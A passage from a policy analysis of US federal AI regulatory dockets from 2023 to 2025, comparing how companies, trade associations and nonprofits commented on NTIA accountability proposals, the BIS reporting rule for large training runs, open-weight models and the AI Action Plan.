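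| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No position | Oppose | No position |

A blank cell means there was no letter text to code on that point, not that the organization took no position. IBM, for example, did file a letter, since Imbue lists it among the companies that mentioned NIST. The Microsoft and Google rows are based on press summaries and quotations, and Microsoft's support for licensing may look unqualified only because a one-line summary leaves out the conditions. SIIA's opposition to a new agency is an inference from the alternative it proposed.

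### One regulator or many

OpenAI and Google were partly answering different questions. OpenAI focused on the model itself, which it thought developers should handle carefully regardless of its later use, while Google focused on AI in use, for example in a bank or a hospital. A government could license the training of a few very capable models and still leave medical AI to the FDA. The companies disagreed more directly about whether the models themselves need a separate regulator.

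Google's main argument was that banking and health care raise different problems and that their regulators already know the industries. The Business Roundtable (2023), which represents chief executives of large US companies, similarly wrote that each organisation should choose safeguards to suit its own industry. A single agency would have to learn every industry or write rules too general to be useful. This argument is persuasive for a loan-scoring system but much less so for a general-purpose model that might help someone launch a cyberattack, because that danger isn't confined to one sector and may exist before the developer has any customers.

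Existing agencies also have gaps in their legal powers. The Washington Examiner noted that NIST cannot enforce rules without more power from Congress. Google's plan partly avoids this problem because NIST would only advise, and sector regulators would enforce. Other commenters thought current law already covered a good deal. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, wrote that some existing rules already took AI into account. Consumer Reports suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across much of the economy. But the FTC mostly acts after a company has misled or harmed consumers, so it would be an odd choice to approve training runs in advance. SIIA proposed a federal law to assign responsibilities and a review of whether agencies needed new powers.

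The argument that AI rules would hurt small firms differs for audits and licensing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that start-ups might merge or stay out of the market as a result. It gave no source for the figure. *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objected to requiring developers to complete a "convoluted and costly certification process" before they could sell anything. Licensing might also deter open-source developers, many of whom have no legal department.

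A high computing threshold addresses much of this concern for licences. Very few companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and an audit would add little to the expenses of those that could. But a small company that sells hiring software could still fall under an audit rule for high-risk uses, however little computing power it had used. Common standards and publicly funded testing tools would probably do more to reduce costs for such companies.

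The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a licensing agency would tend to favour large or well-financed companies and could lead to stagnation and capture, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee*. The companies that asked for a licensing system were among those best able to get licences.

OpenAI's wording partly addresses this objection. If only models more capable than those "previously shown to be safe" need a licence, a start-up that matches last year's best model could go ahead without one, and the duty would fall mainly on whoever is in the lead. But somebody has to decide which models count as safe, and the leading companies would supply much of the expertise. Sector regulators can also depend too heavily on the companies they oversee, and Wagner developed her theory of information capture by looking at ordinary agencies. The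 risk of capture is a reason to design any regulator carefully, and doesn't clearly favour Google's plan over a new agency. Google has since moved closer to supporting a central body. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes the company's proposal for one that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise.

### What NTIA did with the comments

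NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024. Its overview of the comments, *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), lists ten areas of "significant plurality (if not majority)" agreement, including matching duties to risk, combining sector rules with some cross-sector capacity, and a larger federal role. The overview mentions "significant disagreements" but does not describe them or count the letters that took each view.

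Some of the agreement is probably superficial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a larger federal role, meaning more money for NIST and research. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2023), a letter from a consumer advocacy nonprofit, argued that accountability measures must be enforceable and under democratic control. Both positions could count as support for more federal involvement. Imbue found that corporations generally pushed for self-regulation, or for narrow rules where they accepted any, while nonprofits and academics more often wanted legal standards.

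Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, set out eight recommendations for NTIA as the report's principal author. Three concern guidance on audits, disclosure and liability, and two concern support for testing and research. The other three call for regulatory requirements:

- **Audits:** Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk models and systems "as needed". In some cases a developer would need the evaluation or a certificate before release, with further checks afterwards.
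- **Capacity across sectors:** The government should build up a central ability to set common baselines and to keep registries of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits.
- **Contracts:** Companies that sell AI to the government or use it in federally funded work should have to follow sound risk-management practices.

NTIA avoided choosing between Google's plan and a new agency, saying the central work could sit in "existing agencies or new bodies". It came closer to endorsing licences. Its introduction to the report lists "pre-release certification (or licensing) in some cases" among the subjects of one chapter. The recommendation is broader than OpenAI's idea of licensing a few future models, because it covers systems that threaten people's rights as well as their safety. It is also vaguer, because NTIA set no threshold. Axios reported that NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters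 high risk would look different in each sector.

In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that businesses should spend their money on developers and engineers instead of auditors and lawyers. She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. That is an advantage in a field this young, but a company can ignore a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient.

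### Matches and influence

Several of NTIA's recommendations resemble things that companies had asked for, and a few go directly against them.

| Request in a letter | What NTIA recommended |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: compulsory outside testing before release | Compulsory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, sometimes before release |
| Microsoft: a public registry of high-risk systems | A registry of high-risk deployments |
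| Google and SIIA: sector regulators with central coordination | Central capacity to support other agencies, possibly in a new body |
| SIIA and U.S. Chamber of Commerce: fund shared computing and data for researchers | Establish and fund a National AI Research Resource |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce: no compulsory third-party audits | The opposite, for high-risk systems |
| SIIA: leave legal liability out of accountability policy | Work on applying and supplementing liability rules |

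On this evidence, the trade associations lost on two points they cared about, and the frontier developers did rather better. But the table can't show that any letter influenced NTIA. NTIA was already interested in audits before Anthropic commented, as its questions show. With about 175 organisations commenting, almost any recommendation was likely to match somebody's request, and nonprofits and academics had also pressed for enforceable rules. NTIA also met many interested parties outside the docket.

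Government policy had also changed in the meantime. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on red-teaming from leading developers, and in October President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Goodman writes that some of the recommendations elaborate on themes in that order. An agency that follows the President's lead would have produced some of the same recommendations even if nobody had commented. NTIA published no draft before it read the comments, so nobody can compare its positions before and after reading them.

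A specific match would be better evidence than a general one, and there is a possible example outside the report. In June 2023, Anthropic suggested a computing-power threshold of 10^26, the same figure that BIS used in its proposed reporting rule in 2024. Anthropic had called computing power an imperfect stopgap and preferred to regulate models by what they can do. Its suggestion may have influenced the rule, but 10^26 is a round number, and officials could have reached it on their own or heard it in a meeting that left no public record.

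## Reporting large training runs and restricting open weights: two 2024 dockets

Of the five main dockets, only the BIS one contains a draft binding rule, so its letters are the easiest to compare duty by duty. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". This was the executive order's term for general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register that September would have made the survey a regular requirement.

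### Who would have had to report, and when

The duty covered US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the United States. They would have to report any training run above the 10^26 threshold, or any acquisition of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that was under way or planned within six months.

Each company would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notice, for example, would list everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions about the training and its security, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-team tests, and any other safety or national security risks. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

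BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and that a cluster's speed excludes the gains some chips make by skipping zeros. The rule covers a cluster only if its machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the executive order. BIS dropped the order's condition that the machines all sit in one data centre, so a company could not avoid the rule simply by spreading a fast, well-connected cluster over several buildings.

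The two thresholds are closer together than they look:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The smallest reportable cluster, running at full speed, could complete a reportable training run in under two weeks. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, but even at 40% of that maximum the run would take only 29 days, about a third of a quarter.

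The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) includes a similar calculation. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold for clusters, because a cluster of that speed would need about a quarter of a year (116 days at full speed) to reach 10^26 operations. It also noted that a 10^20 cluster could train a biological model above the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations in less than 17 minutes. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

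### Quarterly, half-yearly or annual reports

The three trade associations objected most clearly to the quarterly schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. SIIA (2024) and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* asked for half-yearly or annual reports. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

All three associations argued that BIS had underestimated the work. They divided its estimate of 5,000 hours a year by 15, BIS's upper estimate of the number of companies covered, to get about 333 hours per company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called this a "maximum", but on BIS's figures it is closer to a minimum, since five companies sharing 5,000 hours would spend 1,000 each. None of the associations gave a better estimate, and they cited their members' experience, which outsiders can't check.

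The burden may well be larger than BIS thought, because a single report could involve the people who run the data centres, train the models, test them, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. But even ten times the 333 hours would occupy fewer than two full-time employees, at a company that can afford one of the largest training runs. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported quarterly reports, similarly argued in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance would cost very little compared with training large models or running clusters. SIIA worried about start-ups in particular, but very few start-ups could reach either threshold.

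The Defense Production Act, BIS's own legal basis, supports a stronger argument for fewer reports. An annual survey might be enough to show whether industry can supply the national defence, but BIS justified the quarterly schedule mainly by the need for timely information on safety and security, which is a different purpose. The associations could have pressed this point harder.

If the purpose is early warning, the reporting schedule matters a lot. The effects below would follow if BIS kept the six-month planning window, which none of the associations asked it to lengthen.

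| Schedule | Dates covered by an advance notice | Longest wait to learn of an unplanned run |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | All, each by two notices | About 3 months |
| Half-yearly | All, each by one notice | About 6 months |
| Annual | Half the year | About 12 months |

If reports were due every January and a company planned in March to start a training run in August, BIS would not learn of the run until the following January, months after the model was finished. With quarterly reports, it would learn of the run in April. Annual reporting would therefore make much of the system a record of past runs instead of advance notice.

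The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, considered quarterly reports generally appropriate and anything less frequent than every six months insufficient (MIRI, 2024). The half-yearly option that CCIA and SIIA offered would just meet that minimum, but the Chamber's annual schedule would not.

MIRI also wanted companies to notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. Without such a duty, a developer could start a risky run just after filing a report and say nothing for three months. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommends reports outside the normal schedule. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

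*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. With quarterly reporting, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months. Encode Justice therefore wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before a release, and in the two weeks before or after a large training run.

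Half-yearly reports plus prompt notice of unplanned runs might have been a reasonable compromise. Companies would have written fewer routine reports, and BIS would have learned sooner about the events that mattered most. BIS could probably have adopted this compromise without a new proposal, since it had asked commenters for other ways to get timely information.

### What companies would have to disclose

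Nearly everyone who discussed security wanted BIS to protect the reports better. BIS proposed to receive notices at an ordinary email address, which seems careless for documents that describe where some of the world's most valuable computer files are kept and how they are defended. SIIA warned that someone who broke into an inbox might find both an encrypted attachment and its password. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security Proposed Reporting Requirements* (2024), from the AI testing nonprofit METR, also offered advice on storage.

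The associations also wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. This was a small demand, because BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the President decides that withholding the information would harm the national defence.

Commenters disagreed mainly about how much BIS should collect. SIIA and CCIA asked it to request only essential information. SIIA argued that collecting too much data could leave BIS with less useful information. This resembles Wagner's worry about information capture, though here the regulated industry raised it. MIRI accepted that much of the material was extremely sensitive but argued that this should not excuse weak reporting. It proposed three levels of secrecy, with the strictest for algorithms and security measures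 and a middle level for test results that BIS could share with other agencies.

The Future of Life Institute wanted far more detail on red-team tests, including the raw data, any results the testers had discarded as unusual, and anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and financial ties. It gave a hypothetical example in which a model made a hundred biologists 10% more capable of producing a weapon on average, but ten of them improved by 20% and another ten did not improve. A company that reported only the average would leave out the ten most worrying results.

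The institute also proposed a confidential channel for employees, so that BIS would not depend entirely on what companies chose to report. IAPS suggested a voluntary channel for both staff and third parties. Both proposals address a real weakness in the rule, which would have relied mostly on self-reporting.

Some of the institute's other ideas went well beyond the proposal. It wanted a registry of large collections of advanced chips, reports from chip-makers on big sales, and eventually technology inside the chips to verify their location. BIS already planned to ask owners of large clusters to report, so it might have been able to add a basic registry without a new proposal. It would probably have needed a new proposal to require reports from chip-makers, because that duty would have applied to companies with no training run or cluster of their own.

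SIIA wanted the survey questions to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and more on whether it had put the right safeguards in place. It also wanted BIS to recognise that outside evaluators provide useful evidence but usually can't decide whether a model is fit for release. MIRI wanted BIS to ask who could order a shutdown, what would lead them to do so, and whether the company had practised it.

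SIIA is right that evaluators may see only part of a company's safety work. But a company can believe it has suitable safeguards and still need a plan for when they fail. If BIS had dropped its questions about pauses, it would have lost a way to find out whether companies had such a plan. SIIA presented the change as a request for nuance, so a coder could easily miss that it would weaken the questions.

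### Whether computing power is the right trigger

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the thresholds most harshly. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued that some models trained with a lot of computing power may pose little danger, while a smaller model that performs better could pose much more. The think tank wanted BIS to require reporting based on performance instead, and cited draft guidelines from NIST's AI Safety Institute that based risk assessment on a model's capabilities.

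Supporters of the rule largely agreed that computing power is a poor measure. MIRI noted that fine-tuning, better prompts and outside tools can all make a model more capable with little or no extra training. A model can also improve by using more computing power when it answers a question, as OpenAI's o1 had recently shown. MIRI still thought training compute was the best measure available. The Center for AI Policy supported it as an interim threshold. Encode Justice wanted BIS to review the threshold twice a year and replace it as soon as something better existed.

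The think tank did not address timing. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but can't measure the model's performance until training is at least partly done. A rule based only on performance would therefore lose most of its advance notice. BIS could have used both measures, requiring notices based on computing power and using test results to decide how closely to question each developer.

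A fixed threshold would also become less useful over time. MIRI cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the operations, and would not have to report the run. MIRI therefore thought BIS might need to lower the threshold. BIS suggested that its updates might limit how many more companies the rule covered, which sounds more like raising the threshold.

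SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to adopt a common method of counting operations, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers. Without a common method, two companies could count the same run differently and only one might report it. CCIA also complained that BIS's definition of "training" was unclear. BIS included fine-tuning but did not explain whether a company should add together several stages that were each below 10^26 operations. The associations did not oppose the threshold itself.

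Encode Justice found a similar gap for biological models. The lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. If "primarily" means more than half, the lower threshold would cover a model trained on 60 units of biological data out of 100 but not one trained on 80 out of 200, even though the second used more biological data.

### Does asking for less amount to resistance?

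The main stances are easier to compare side by side.

| Commenter | Quarterly reports | Computing threshold | Detailed answers to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Support if narrowed to annual | No position | No position |
| CCIA | Support if narrowed to half-yearly or annual | No position, but wants a common way of counting | Support if narrowed to essential data |
| SIIA | Support if narrowed to half-yearly or annual | No position, but wants a common way of counting | Support if narrowed to national security needs |
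| Center for Data Innovation | No position | Oppose | Support if narrowed for open-source models |
| MIRI | Support, with extra reports for unplanned events | Support for now | Support, and wants more |
| Center for AI Policy | Support | Support for now | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Support, with extra reports within a week | Support, perhaps lower for clusters | Support, and wants more |
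| Encode Justice | Support, with extra reports around runs and releases | Support for now | Support |

All three associations asked BIS to narrow the reporting duty, and none asked it to withdraw the proposal. Under the coding rule suggested earlier, narrowing counts as opposition if the narrowed duty would no longer apply to the companies behind the letter. None of these requests would have exempted those companies. Under the Chamber's version, every company covered by the BIS proposal would still have had to report, but less often.

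The associations also never claimed that BIS lacked the power to collect safety reports under a law about defence supplies. A determined opponent would probably have put that claim on record for a later court case. SIIA described BIS's expertise as an important reason for giving it the job.

So "support if narrowed" is a fair code for a request for half-yearly reports. It is too generous for a request for annual reports if the rule's aim was early warning, because annual reports would have left half the year without advance notice. The Chamber's letter is therefore the closest of the three to resistance, though it is the shortest and asks for the fewest changes. It is also the least enthusiastic, because the Chamber never endorsed the rule's aim.

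The three letters overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence of what industry thought. They contain the same calculation of hours, the same request about freedom of information, and the same question about whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported. The associations may have shared drafts or heard the same complaints from the same members, so their judgements on the workload could all reflect one company's view.

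### Where the frontier developers stood

The positions of the companies that would have done the reporting are harder to determine. Web searches found no letter to BIS from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, but any of them may still have sent one. Associations and nonprofits often post their letters on their own websites, while a company may leave its letter on Regulations.gov, where a general search can miss it. It is also unclear whether Google and Meta wrote. A researcher would need to check the complete list of submissions in docket BIS-2024-0047 before recording "no letter" for any of the five companies.

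Even the full list might not establish the companies' positions, because a company could have put its most sensitive arguments only in the confidential version of its letter or let an association comment on its behalf.

At least one of the companies developing the largest models probably helped with SIIA's letter. SIIA commented on the contents of the January 2024 survey, including its questions on performance benchmarks and dangerous capabilities, and BIS had sent that survey to the companies it thought were developing those models. The requests about pauses and outside evaluators may therefore be among the best available clues to what frontier developers disliked, though they can't be attributed to any particular company.

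### What happened to the rule

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and there is no sign that it has since issued one or formally withdrawn the proposal. The rule's title appears in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but that does not show that BIS was still working on it, because federal regulatory agendas also list actions that agencies have finished or dropped.

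BIS might still have been able to survey developers after the revocation. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and BIS had also relied on an older executive order that delegated powers under the Act to the Commerce Department. But BIS no longer had an instruction to survey developers, and the revoked order had supplied the proposal's main definitions and thresholds. In October 2024, the Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly by statute, which would have been much harder for a new president to remove.

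The associations had asked for fewer reports and ended up with no rule, but the change of president explains this far better than their letters do. BIS never published its response to the comments, so nobody can tell whether it would have accepted half-yearly reports or a different threshold.

### The open-weights docket

In February 2024, the same executive order led NTIA to ask what the government should do about dual-use foundation models "with Widely Available Model Weights". BIS had proposed only to collect information, but NTIA was considering whether developers should be allowed to publish their models at all.

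Publishing weights is almost impossible to undo. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't cut off a criminal who uses it or force anyone to install a safer version, and users can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. But published weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let small companies adapt it and run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer. A restriction makes most sense if a model adds a serious danger beyond those already posed by other models or search engines.

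A coder would have to separate several positions in this docket: opposing any limit, accepting safety tests before publication, supporting restrictions only above some future level of danger, and wanting restrictions immediately. The code "supports open models" would be too vague, because a company could praise open models in general and still want the government to stop the most dangerous ones from being published.

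The companies also had different commercial interests. In early 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their leading models and kept the weights private. Google kept its strongest models private but had begun to publish smaller ones. Limits on publication would have threatened Meta's approach and might have reduced the competition OpenAI and Anthropic faced from free models. A letter that matched a company's business model would therefore be weak evidence of a sincere view about safety. A letter from Meta in favour of strict limits, or from Anthropic against any limits, would be stronger evidence.

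These interests don't establish the companies' stances, however, and it would be wrong to code Meta as opposed to restricting open weights, or Anthropic as supportive, without quoting their letters to NTIA. A company that keeps its own weights private may still see no reason to forbid others from publishing theirs.

The 2023 accountability docket offers some indirect evidence, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was answering a question about open weights. OpenAI suggested security measures for licence holders. If those included keeping weights secret, its licence would have ruled out publishing the most capable future models. Anthropic worried that auditors might leak weights. Both positions fit the companies' own practice.

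In the BIS docket, the Center for Data Innovation objected that reporting who owns and possesses a model's weights makes little sense for open-source projects, which may have many informal contributors in several countries. It feared that the paperwork would discourage people from contributing, and asked BIS to adjust the requirement.

This concern is reasonable for small projects, but they would almost never have reached 10^26 operations. Any open model above that threshold would most likely have come from a large company that knew who had trained it. The think tank is right that some of the questions don't suit open models, since a developer that has published its weights can't list everyone who has them or describe how it keeps them secret. BIS could have let such a developer answer that the weights were public and still required its red-team results, which matter more when nobody can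 recall the model.

In July 2024, NTIA advised monitoring open weights without restricting them immediately, a cautious choice for an agency that could only advise. Developers could keep publishing weights, and those who wanted limits could still hope for them if the evidence became worse. But monitoring depends on information, and the government could have learned from the BIS reports which very large models were coming and how they had performed in dangerous-capability tests. When the BIS rule stalled, the government lost a planned source of the evidence it would have needed to decide whether to restrict anything.

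In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Developers faced a new restriction on sending private weights abroad but no new one on publishing weights worldwide. This makes more sense if the most dangerous models were all private at the time, but it gave developers no reason to keep the next dangerous model private. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

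Federal policy then moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight models, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings.

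## Preemption, government testing and agent security: the 2025 and 2026 dockets

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, and two weeks later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what to put in it. Frontier developers' letters are hard to find in the BIS docket, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all responded openly to OSTP. However, OSTP's question was very different from the one BIS had asked.

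### How the request shaped the answers

OSTP wanted actions that would enhance American "dominance" in AI. It also said it aimed to avoid unnecessary burdens, which presupposed that some requirements were a burden and made it easy for companies to complain about them.

Many of the letters echo the President's order. OpenAI (2025) opened its letter with a line from the order about "global dominance" and then attacked "overly burdensome state laws". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that AI policymaking had given "disproportionate attention to the risks". Even Anthropic (2025), which wanted the government to do more testing, began by supporting the effort to strengthen "America's dominance". Praise for American leadership in this docket is about as uninformative as the friendly opening of a letter to BIS, so a coder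 should skip it.

The reported number of comments grew after the docket closed on 15 March. TechTarget reported more than 8,700 soon afterwards, but the White House (2025) published over 10,000 in April, even though NITRD had by then removed duplicates and off-topic submissions. The most likely explanation is that staff were still processing emailed comments when they gave the first figure.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that 755 of these comments came from organisations. Individuals sent more than 9,000, and nearly all of them were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work.

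### What five developers asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject.

OpenAI proposed that companies work with a federal office, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participants would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. They would also get classified information about threats and an easier route to government contracts. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that preempting state rules would need an act of Congress.

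OpenAI's proposal would favor the companies. States would lose the power to enforce a whole class of safety law, while each company would decide how much access to give in return, since OpenAI suggested no minimum. Companies would have a reason to join because only participants would get relief from the state laws.

OpenAI's main evidence that state rules were a burden was a count of 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures. But the relief it described covered state regulations "that focus on frontier model security", and its one example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Most of the 781 bills were probably about other subjects, such as deepfakes or automated hiring. Read literally, the proposal would have left most state AI rules in place while removing those on the safety of OpenAI's most capable models.

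Google wanted Congress to preempt state laws that "affect frontier AI models", a phrase that could cover more laws than OpenAI's wording. It also wanted a national approach to privacy. It didn't offer anything specific in exchange, but it wanted the Commerce Department to be able to run "voluntary technical evaluations" of models for national security risks.

Google also proposed a "test once, run everywhere" approach, in which only a developer's home government would need to test a model and other countries would accept the result. Duplicate tests waste time, and a government with access to classified information about weapons may well be the best tester. But if the American test is voluntary, a foreign government that agreed to this approach might be relying on a test that an American developer could decline.

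Google mostly opposed new duties. It thought developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model, and it objected to disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. It also wrote that governments generally shouldn't impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". That sentence is in a passage about foreign rules, but its wording would rule out a training licence anywhere. Fortune (2025) noted that Google did not oppose federal regulation that dealt with specific applications.

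Anthropic asked for more government involvement than the others. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company wanted tighter controls on chip exports and federal oversight of national security testing. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study of the docket, quotes Anthropic's letter as saying that if there is evidence that AI poses critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". This would be a binding duty, but Anthropic made it conditional and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

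None of Anthropic's six recommendations seems to be about state law. A forum post, *Anthropic’s submission to the White House’s RFI on AI policy*, lists their subjects as government testing, export controls, security at AI labs, energy, government use of AI and tracking economic effects.

The stances below for Microsoft and Meta are based on the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote or describe. A blank cell again means there was no letter text to code on that point.

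| Company | Preemption of state law | Government testing of models | Export controls | New safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support, for frontier model security | Support if voluntary | Support if narrowed: more countries with easy access, no caps on computing power for them | Oppose at state level; no position on federal duties |
| Google | Support, for laws affecting frontier models | Support if voluntary | Support if narrowed to the most pertinent risks | Oppose broad disclosure and checks on model development |
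| Anthropic | No position | Support | Support, and wants stricter ones | Support if narrowed to national security testing |
| Microsoft | | | | Prefers voluntary frameworks |
| Meta | Support | | Oppose for open weights | Oppose at state level |

The export positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Google, an American cloud provider, complained that the January 2025 export rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Meta, which gave its weights away, said controls on open weights would only help rivals such as China. The tighter chip controls Anthropic requested would handicap its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's support for compulsory testing is more informative about its safety position, because it would have to take the tests too.

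Anthropic also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". This is the clearest statement on weights from any of the closed developers, though it does not ask the government to ban publishing weights domestically. OpenAI was noncommittal, writing that the country needed both open and closed models and that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protection with the spread of American models.

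Of the three developers with substantial letters in both 2023 and 2025, OpenAI changed its position the most. In 2023 it suggested that the government might license the most capable future models. The 2025 request did not ask about licensing, but OpenAI described its whole relationship with the federal government as voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a licence. In both years, Google wanted sector rules with NIST in an advisory role, and Anthropic wanted compulsory testing, although by 2025 Anthropic had tied that requirement to national security.

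### Two studies of the whole docket

Carvão and colleagues read 45 comments closely and used an AI model to classify all 10,068. The model assigned each commenter to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society, and gave each comment up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. It discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

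To check the method, the team compared two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on about 99% of the institution types and 85% of the worldviews, and the team chose Gemini because it was cheaper. However, the team reports no score against human codes like the one Tran and colleagues gave for citations.

The categories cause bigger problems than the model does. "Civil Society" includes every trade association, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is counted alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It also includes all private individuals and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. If IAPP's count of 755 organisations is about right, roughly 490 of the 9,318 Civil Society comments came from organisations and the other 95% came from individuals. The chart of civil society's worldviews therefore mostly shows what individuals wrote.

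The worldview labels also depend on OSTP's question, which asked how to enhance American dominance. The model had to use the label "national security hawk" for any comment that stressed American AI leadership in international competition. A company could therefore receive that label for repeating the question.

Readers also can't infer a company's stance on a specific rule from its worldview. Carvão and colleagues place Anthropic among both the safety advocates and the hawks, but a reader wouldn't know from either label that it accepted a testing duty.

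The close reading of 45 letters is more useful. It found that the technology industry agreed on little besides American leadership. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put speed first. IBM and Microsoft talked more about trust and documentation but wanted most measures to be voluntary. IBM, for example, preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and True Ventures called state impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". The industry generally showed little interest in safety requirements, with Anthropic the notable exception.

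Preemption was one of the issues that most clearly divided industry from the advocacy groups. Most of the companies and associations that raised it wanted one national standard, while groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation were more inclined to let states experiment.

A few of the quotations need checking against the letters. Carvão and colleagues say that Amazon saw openness as a vulnerability, but the words they quote are about using AI for cyber defence. They also attribute the phrase "voluntary—rather than compulsory" standards to both ServiceNow, a software company, and Johnson & Johnson, a healthcare company. The companies may have worked from the same draft, or the researchers may have mistakenly attributed one company's words to the other.

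IAPP compared the main themes of the 755 organisational comments with the finished plan. It found that some organisations mainly wanted faster innovation, while others wanted more federal guardrails. Many supported NIST's voluntary risk framework, and some wanted NIST to become an independent regulator. IAPP did not count how many organisations took each view.

### The requests and the finished plan

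The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. It is advisory and lacks the force of law, so a request it adopted became a recommendation to federal agencies. Three executive orders published with the plan do bind agencies.

| Request | Who made it | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preempt state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No preemption, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds |
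| Voluntary federal evaluation of models | OpenAI, Google | More evaluation work for NIST |
| Compulsory national security testing | Anthropic | No such duty |
| Stricter export controls | Anthropic | More emphasis on controls, though less than Anthropic wanted |
| Easier exports to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | An executive order promoting exports of American AI |
| Support for open models | Meta | Encouraged |
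| More energy and faster permits for data centres | Google, Anthropic | Largely granted |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Nothing in the plan, though the President supported the idea in his launch speech |
| A national privacy law | Google | Nothing |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Many other organisations | Nothing beyond some work for NIST |

Anthropic was fairly pleased with the AI Action Plan. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission, but still called for strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development.

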